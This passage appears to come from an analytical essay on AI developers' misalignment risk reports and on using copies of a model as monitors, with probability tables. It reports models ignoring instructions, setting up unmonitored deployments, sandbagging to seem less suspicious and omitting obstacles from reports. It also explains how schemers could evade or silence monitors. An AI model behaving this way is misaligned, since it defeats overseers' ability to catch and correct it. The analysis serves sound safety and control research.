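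Anthropic's least reassuring ratings are for this pathway. It had seen Mythos Preview ignore instructions in order to get around technical obstacles, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would set up an unmonitored deployment just to avoid a limit on its permissions. Anthropic found it only weakly reassuring that the model probably wasn't inclined to do this, and moderately reassuring that it probably had no interest in using the deployment for harm. A partly misaligned model with no long-term plan could therefore create the conditions for severe harm while trying to finish an ordinary task.

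METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's findings, says that agents in that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. This fits the idea that starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going.

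A developer facing partial misalignment can let copies of the model search job lists and logs for unexplained activity, since there may be too many records for people to read. Most copies would have no reason to hide what they found. But the developer still needs limits on who may launch jobs, controls on access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and independent records of computer use. These measures work whether or not the model is misaligned. Some also block an action before it happens, whereas a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

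### How Anthropic combined the risks in August

In February, Anthropic focused on ruling out coherent misaligned goals. It argued that if Opus 4.6 had none, the model was very unlikely to be systematically resisting tests and safeguards, and the safeguards could handle occasional lapses. Anthropic acknowledged that its case against dangerous context-dependent misalignment was somewhat weaker and depended more on the specific scenarios it had tested.

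In August, Anthropic gave partial misalignment its own place in the argument. It divided the risk from its eight pathways, leaving aside misalignment that somebody had deliberately engineered, into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think its models have. The rest is unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent. For each part:

expected harm = chance it exists × harm if it does × share that safeguards don't prevent

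| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm to expect before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, taking chance and severity together | Likely |

The argument against pervasive misalignment is mostly that it is absent. Anthropic had not seen it in earlier models, had found it difficult to produce by accident, and had found no sign of it in training or testing. The argument about context-dependent misalignment is that, even if present, it would probably do little harm, partly because a model would have to get many things right to complete any of the pathways.

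For reversible threats from use inside the company, Anthropic's case that safeguards would prevent catastrophe has four steps: a model would probably have to make several attempts, some of these would happen where monitors could see them, a monitor would catch at least one, and people would then respond in time. If each step had a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66 percent of the time. The first step is the most doubtful for a partly misaligned model, because a rare trigger might produce only one attempt.

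Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's tests and monitors are unlikely to contain the harm from severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, because they have already failed to reveal it. Anthropic claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to contain it, which partly meets the objection. It would still be a mistake to apply a monitor's success rate against ordinary models to one that has evaded detection for months.

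He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are a sufficient guide to what else might go wrong. Anthropic has thought about how to block these eight, so its success with them is weaker evidence about threats it hasn't considered. His example is the events at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face attack, where much of the harm was incidental to the agents' goals. A partly misaligned model seems especially likely to cause such incidental harm, since it may have no larger aim that would lead it to follow one of the eight pathways.

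### How much depends on models being bad at hiding

Anthropic's first claim in August was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. A model with such capabilities could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, disguise its actions and choose the right moment to act. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

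The example below illustrates why, using invented values for chance, harm and the share of harm that safeguards don't prevent. The unit of harm is the amount that known misalignment does.

| Kind of misalignment | If models hide things badly | If models hide things well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 9 |
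| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 9.8 |

The total is 14 times as high, although no single number rises more than tenfold. The safeguards prevent less harm of every kind, because monitors miss more. The chance of pervasive misalignment also rises, because a clean record is weaker evidence about a model that can hide things well. The chance of context-dependent misalignment stays the same in this example, because a model with an obscure trigger doesn't need to hide anything to pass the tests.

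The evidence for the claim is decent but comes mostly from tests. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it completed hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena without detection about 3.8 percent of the time, which is still low but higher than the roughly zero rate of earlier models. Anthropic was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at acting at a specified low rate. It thinks the model is unlikely to have failed on purpose. In one other test, however, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious.

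This reasoning is unavoidably circular, because a model that was good at hiding things might hide that too. Mowshowitz makes this point but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and finds some reassurance in evidence from the models' internal states. Kumari reports that Anthropic warned in August that its models might understand its monitoring better than researchers believed. If so, Anthropic could be less confident that they would fail to exploit gaps.

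OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This isn't evidence about Claude, but the claim about covert capabilities needs new support for each generation of models, and Anthropic's August argument covers only models that existed by 15 July.

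### Why the rating rose from very low to low

Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, and again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. According to Axios, Anthropic raised the rating to low in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims would have supported rating the risk from natural misalignment on the eight pathways as very low, but the company chose low because it had become less certain. It also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total risk couldn't be rated very low. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and thinks the uncertainty about the whole approach would justify it even for someone who accepted every claim.

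The incidents added to the known misalignment and also cast doubt on the chain of safeguards. Anthropic discovered the attacks only through a later search, which Mowshowitz says followed the events at OpenAI. He asks whether a company that missed this would notice a model misbehaving in its internal work. The question is fair, although monitoring of test runs may differ from monitoring of internal use.

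Anthropic also set the August rating before it had finished analyzing the incidents. It didn't conclude until September that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. These faults make it harder to treat known misalignment as harmless overeagerness, even though they don't amount to an interest in any of the eight pathways. This is particularly true for a rogue deployment, which a reckless agent could start without any larger aim.

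### What METR accepted and questioned

Outside reviewers can test this reasoning, but their conclusions depend on what a company lets them see. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the Summer 2025 pilot. After Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other materials, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low.

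METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received from Anthropic on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March version. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places. According to PulseAugur, an automated news summary, two of METR's main concerns were that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour. The second applies especially to partial misalignment.

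The outside review of the August report's argument about misalignment is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's response to the risk report as questioning its methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

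A reviewer might accept the rating because current models seem too limited to cause a catastrophe, yet doubt that Anthropic's claims about rare triggers establish this. Reviewers who have only the company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence and whether something obvious is missing, but they can't discover a trigger that the company missed. The October review therefore adds little independent evidence about how often Claude models are misaligned, even if its reasoning is sound. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to take place on different terms.

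METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

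That review concerns a different threat, so it doesn't count against Anthropic's claims about context-dependent misalignment. But if AI is speeding up research, models may gain covert capabilities sooner after each report, and a rating based on July's models will go out of date faster.

### Whether other developers make the same distinction

It isn't clear whether Google, Meta or OpenAI also distinguish pervasive from context-dependent misalignment when they assess risk. All three took part in METR's pilot exercise in early 2026, but it was about whether agents could start rogue deployments, which a developer can study without deciding how widespread the agents' misalignment is.

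OpenAI's November system card, as Mowshowitz presents it, mostly compares particular behaviours in new models with the same behaviours in GPT-6 Astra. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Whether or not OpenAI uses Anthropic's categories, a customer can learn from this that the models' reports need checking.

Suppose a model sometimes leaves problems out of its reports. A developer that wanted to use it to monitor another copy of itself would need to know when it does this. If the model omits obstacles only from reports on its own unfinished work, it might still report a copy's failures fully. If it tends to omit awkward facts from any report, it would also do so when monitoring a copy. An overall rate of omission can't distinguish these cases, so the developer would have to test the model in the monitoring role as well.

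## Whether it is safe to rely on misalignment being partial

A developer choosing a reviewer for the login program doesn't know which kind of misalignment its model has, if any. A copy of the model is probably a good reviewer if the misalignment is partial, and a useless one if it is pervasive. The developer should weigh these possibilities by how likely each is given that an author has tried to plant a back door, because the reviewer helps only if there is a back door to stop.

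### Which kind of model an attempt would come from

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model is a pervasive schemer and a 99 percent chance that it is partly misaligned. A schemer acts on every serious opportunity, while a partly misaligned model acts only on the 0.1 percent where its trigger is present. Among 100,000 models that fit these odds, each with one serious opportunity, the 1,000 schemers would make 1,000 attempts and the other 99,000 models would make 99. The 1 percent of models that are schemers would therefore make about 91 percent of the attempts.

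If the schemers are patient and act on only 1 percent of opportunities, they make 10 attempts. The other models still make 99, so the schemers' share of attempts falls to about 9 percent.

We can calculate the cover-up probability *c* from these shares if we assume that a schemer's copy always stays silent and a partly misaligned author's copy stays silent 5 percent of the time. As in the earlier example, an honest copy catches 90 percent of harmful changes and the trusted monitor catches 60 percent, so the copy is the better monitor if *c* is below one third.

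| | Schemers act on every opportunity | Schemers act on 1% of opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by schemers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Attempts by partly misaligned models | 99 | 99 |
| Chance that an attempt is a schemer's | 91% | 9% |
| *c* | 91% | 14% |
| Share of attempts a copy catches | 8% | 78% |
| Share the trusted monitor catches | 60% | 60% |

With these figures, the copy is better as long as schemers make fewer than about 30 percent of the attempts, which happens when they act on fewer than about 4 percent of their opportunities.

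The copy's advantage over the trusted monitor is fragile. If the author's trigger reached the reviewer half the time and always kept it from flagging the attempt, *c* would be about 55 percent and the trusted monitor would be better, even though patient schemers made only 9 percent of the attempts. The example also leaves out fully aligned models, which make no attempts. If 90 percent of the models were aligned, 9 percent were partly misaligned and 1 percent were patient schemers, the schemers would make 53 percent of the attempts.

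The 1 percent figure depends on how reliably testing exposes pervasive misalignment. Suppose the developer started with a 5 percent chance that the model was pervasively misaligned, and its alignment assessment would expose such a model four times out of five. A clean result would then lower the chance to about 1 percent. If the assessment could never expose such a model, the chance would stay at 5 percent. Even patient schemers would then make about 34 percent of the attempts, which is enough to make the trusted monitor the better choice.

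Redwood Research calls this chance of detection the reliability of the assessment. Nobody has measured it well for a real schemer. In its March review, METR said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. But METR agreed that the overall risk was very low.

### How a schemer might respond to its monitor

A patient schemer makes fewer attempts for the copy to cover up, so the copy compares better with the trusted monitor. But the schemer is presumably waiting for its best opportunities, so each attempt may do more harm. If each did more than about four times as much harm as a partly misaligned model's attempt, the trusted monitor would prevent more harm than the copy.

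A schemer might also hold back while a trusted monitor reads its work, then stop holding back once it works out that its reviewer is a copy. With patient schemers, the trusted monitor misses about 44 of the 109 attempts. Replacing it with copies would lower the number of missed attempts to about 24 (44 percent fewer) if the schemers carried on as before, but raise it to about 1,014 (23 times as many) if they began to act on every opportunity.

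A trusted monitor would soon catch a schemer that acts on every opportunity. If the monitor catches 60 percent of attempts, the schemer has about a 1 percent chance of getting through five opportunities unnoticed. So if five serious opportunities passed without an alarm, such schemers' share of later attempts would fall from 91 percent to about 9 percent.

Five reviews in which a copy of the model flags nothing would not reassure a developer that the model isn't a schemer, because a schemer's copy never flags anything. A developer that replaces its trusted monitor with a copy loses protection against a schemer and one of its best ways to discover that it has one.

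### Reasons to rely on the assumption

The main benefit of relying on partial misalignment is a more capable monitor. Anthropic's April tests give some idea of how much capability matters. Opus 4.6 caught 70 percent of one set of hidden side tasks when it had to judge a transcript immediately and 93 percent when it could reason first. On a harder benchmark, its detection rate fell from 87 to 63 percent in longer transcripts. As agents take on longer jobs, an older monitor may fall further behind. But these tests didn't use Mythos Preview as the monitor, so they don't show how much better a copy would have been.

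Worst-case safeguards are also expensive, mostly because they take up people's time. A copy of the model may well cost more to run than an older model, but it can resolve a suspicion about difficult code that would otherwise take an engineer an afternoon to check.

A developer that refuses to trust copies may also leave some work unchecked. In April, Anthropic's main automatic monitoring didn't cover most evaluations, the kind of work in which Claude models had already attacked real organisations or would later do so. If nobody would otherwise read a transcript, the alternative to using a copy is to miss everything. The break-even value of *c* then rises to 100 percent, because even a copy that usually covers up would catch something.

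A sceptic can answer that a trusted monitor could also read the unchecked work, probably for less money. METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, which doesn't require copies. Unchecked work therefore justifies using copies only where a weaker model can't judge it. Even there, a copy could make things worse if engineers read less carefully because it had approved the work.

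Redwood Research has suggested that current alignment assessments aren't critical, because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, a developer's mistakes about its monitors are unlikely to be catastrophic for now. This is a reasonable argument for trying copies of the model as monitors early, while mistakes do less harm, but it does little to justify building a company's permanent review system around them.

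### Reasons not to

Assuming that misalignment is partial does the most harm when the model is actually a schemer. In the example, replacing the trusted monitor with a copy of the author raises the catch rate for partly misaligned authors from 60 to about 86 percent, but lowers it for schemers from 60 percent to zero. A schemer could also use several missed back doors together, which a model with one rare trigger could seldom do.

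People who favour copies can reply that the calculation already allows for this loss by giving pervasive misalignment a probability. But the answer changes when the schemer's rate of action rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, and nobody knows that rate to within a factor of ten. When plausible inputs give opposite answers, it makes sense to care more about avoiding the error that is harder to undo.

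The developer also doesn't know in which contexts the model is misaligned. In February, Anthropic said it knew of no way to fully rule out new forms of context-dependent misalignment in scenarios it hadn't tested. Reviewing access-control code could be one of those scenarios. A developer that uses a copy only for that job can focus its testing there, but the tests help only if they contain whatever triggers the misalignment.

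Outside evidence doesn't justify treating the danger as remote. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) repeats its finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Such a motive needn't be pervasive, since it might come only from trying to finish a task. METR also pointed out in March that a prompt that triggers misalignment in an agent could plausibly trigger it in the agent's monitors too. In that case, the misalignment being partial wouldn't make the copy safe to use.

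### When related models supply the evidence

Some of the evidence that a model isn't a schemer comes from closely related models or from the model itself. Anthropic checked whether any of the training environments (automatically scored tasks) for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might reward seeking power. Opus 4.5 scored the environments for Opus 4.6, and an early version of Mythos Preview scored those for Mythos Preview.

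No environment scored above 18 out of 100 in either check. In the Mythos Preview check, people reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the few the scan had failed to process, and found nothing concerning. But nobody seems to have systematically reviewed the environments that scored 5 or less, which is where a scorer protecting a bad environment would have put it.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring. The models didn't mention the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and the company treated this as some evidence that they wouldn't exploit those weaknesses. But a schemer that knew about them would give the same answer as an honest model that didn't.

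Circular evidence of this kind is weaker, but it is still useful. Suppose an honest grader would expose a pervasive schemer 80 percent of the time, but there is a 50 percent chance that the grader shares the schemer's goal and would not report it. The assessment would then expose the schemer only 40 percent of the time. A clean result would lower the probability of pervasive misalignment from 5 percent to about 3 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the grader were known to be honest.

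Claude models show little sign of protecting one another in this way. Anthropic's August report included a review written by Claude, and Mowshowitz notes that the review raised one of his own concerns, that training might have been fitted too closely to the tests. This is mildly encouraging, although a scheming model might lose little by making a criticism that people were already making.

A related model can also weaken the evidence through an honest mistake. For example, Anthropic's agent search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth attack. Anthropic found them while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. A second search by the same agent might have missed them again.

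The best answer to circularity is evidence that doesn't depend on a related model. Such evidence can come from people reading a sample of the transcripts, outside researchers attacking the monitors, and customers complaining when a released model behaves strangely. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using it for weeks without major incidents. But public use can't provide evidence about a model that isn't released, and according to Axios, Anthropic doesn't plan to release the internal model it calls Model 2.

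METR recommended using several different language models for important checks such as the scan for power-seeking, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements. A model from another company may make many of the same mistakes, as the studies of correlated errors found, but it is less likely to share a hidden goal.

### Replacing the trusted monitor or adding to it

Most of the danger comes from removing the trusted monitor. A developer can instead keep it, add a copy, and have a person review any change that either one flags. The table uses the same figures as before and assumes that the two monitors' misses are independent when the author is partly misaligned.

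| Arrangement | Catches from a partly misaligned author | Catches from a pervasive schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitor alone | 60% | 60% |
| Copy alone | 86% | 0% |
| Both, and either alarm counts | 94% | 60% |
| Both, and only a joint alarm counts | 51% | 0% |

If an alarm from either monitor triggers a review, a schemer's copy can withhold its own alarm but can't cancel the trusted monitor's. Adding the copy therefore helps the developer a lot if the misalignment is partial and does no harm if it is pervasive. If a review requires both alarms, the copy can prevent the review by not raising an alarm, and the pair is worse than the trusted monitor alone, whether the misalignment is partial or pervasive.

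Counting an alarm from either monitor produces more false alarms. In April, Anthropic's fuller monitor flagged about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic, and a second stage filtered out 95 percent of those flags. At those rates, the trusted monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless transcripts, and 50 would reach a person. If a copy raised the same number on different transcripts, 100 in total would reach a person.

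If staff can read only 50 alarms and choose them at random from the combined pile, they will read only about half of the real ones, even if the filter never discards a real alarm. The pair would then stop 47 percent of a partly misaligned author's back doors and 30 percent of a schemer's, both worse than the 60 percent that the trusted monitor stops alone. A schemer's copy could make this worse by raising false alarms on purpose.

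The developer can avoid this by giving the trusted monitor its own queue, which reviewers always read first. They then spend any remaining time on changes that only the copy has flagged. If no time remains, the developer has to hire more reviewers or go without the copy's alarms. It shouldn't make time for those alarms by reducing the trusted monitor's coverage, because that gives up the protection that adding a copy was supposed to preserve.

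An alarm also has to get through every step between the monitor and a person. Anthropic reported that its monitor had flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the monitoring system. The system's second stage probably filtered them out because it prioritized high-risk pathways. In a small test, that stage forwarded four of five planted transcripts. If a developer used a copy of the monitored model to do this filtering, it would unintentionally let the copy block alarms.

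Replacement is easier to defend when a missed problem would be easy to reverse, or when the trusted monitor understands so little of the work that its alarms are close to random. Neither condition holds for the login program.

### How to write the assumption down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a risk report, which describes how much risk a company thinks exists without claiming to have reached a level fixed in advance. A developer that replaces its trusted monitor needs something closer to a safety case, because replacing it is sound only if *c* is below a particular number.

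Anthropic's February report explicitly assumes that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals but may have rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment, some of which could arise in settings relevant to the risk pathways. Stating this assumption makes clear what the rest of the argument depends on. The assumption would not be enough to justify a same-model monitor, because reviewing could be one of the affected settings.

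For the login program, the developer might write that when copies of this version of the model review access-control code, they cover up for a misbehaving author less than one third of the time. The statement should also specify what the reviewer reads, because a result for reviewers that see only finished changes doesn't carry over to reviewers that also see the author's notes.

The scope of a safety conclusion has to include who uses the model and how. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report applied its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope, as METR noted in its review. METR later objected that the February 2026 report had left out the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. Similar gaps arise with an AI code reviewer, since an assumption that holds when it only suggests changes may fail once it can approve them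 without a person.

The evidence should address partial misalignment and scheming separately. Reviews that contain known triggers can show how often a partly misaligned reviewer covers up misbehaviour. They provide almost no evidence about a schemer that recognises the tests, so the developer needs a separate argument that its model isn't a schemer. For each piece of evidence, the developer should record which model did the grading and how much of that grading a person checked.

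### What should make a developer withdraw it

The developer should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind about whether the misalignment is partial. METR criticised Anthropic in March for never saying, even roughly, what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence for or against a model having dangerous coherent goals. Without such a standard, a company can treat each new incident as an isolated exception.

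A single confirmed cover-up in real work should be enough for the developer to suspend the use of copies, rather than fix that one case and carry on. In the example with patient schemers, an attempt has a 9 percent chance of coming from a schemer. If the developer then finds that the reviewer recognised the back door and left it out of its report, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a schemer's copy always does this and a partly misaligned author's copy does it only one time in 20.

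Other discoveries would undermine the assumption less directly. The developer might find the same hidden aim in unrelated kinds of work, learn that a known trigger affects reviewers, or discover that its tests missed part of the work they were supposed to cover. In each case, the developer should return to the trusted monitor while it investigates.

Developers should also decide again whether to rely on misalignment being partial whenever they introduce a new model, a new tool or a new form of shared memory, even if they have seen no new evidence of misalignment. Anthropic says its April assessment doesn't automatically extend to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of finetuning. It also thinks a new internal tool could bring out behaviour that nobody has seen. Redwood Research expects misalignment to spread more easily during deployment as agents gain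 longer memories and access to more of a company's work.

A company may be tempted to change a condition once it is met. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed one of a leading developer's risk thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He thinks developers should sometimes be able to relax their rules, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. A developer could guard against this by giving the power to suspend the faster reviews to someone outside the team that wants them.

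Even strictly enforced conditions may come too late. Anthropic argues that a model that attacks at all would probably do so more than once, which would give people a chance to respond. It assumes that a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with independent probability *p*. When *n* is large, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37 percent, which occurs when *p* is 1/*n*. The model is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

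But at this rate, a model has about a 37 percent chance of never attacking and a 26 percent chance of attacking more than once. Among models that attack at all, 58 percent attack exactly once. If the rate were a tenth as high, as it might be with a rare trigger, 95 percent would attack exactly once, and the developer could have no warning before the attack that does the damage.

The developer therefore shouldn't count on withdrawing the assumption in time to prevent actions that nobody can reverse, such as letting a model's weights leave the company. For code, it can keep a list of every change that only a copy of the model has reviewed. If it later withdraws the assumption, people and a different model can recheck those changes, starting with those to the login program.
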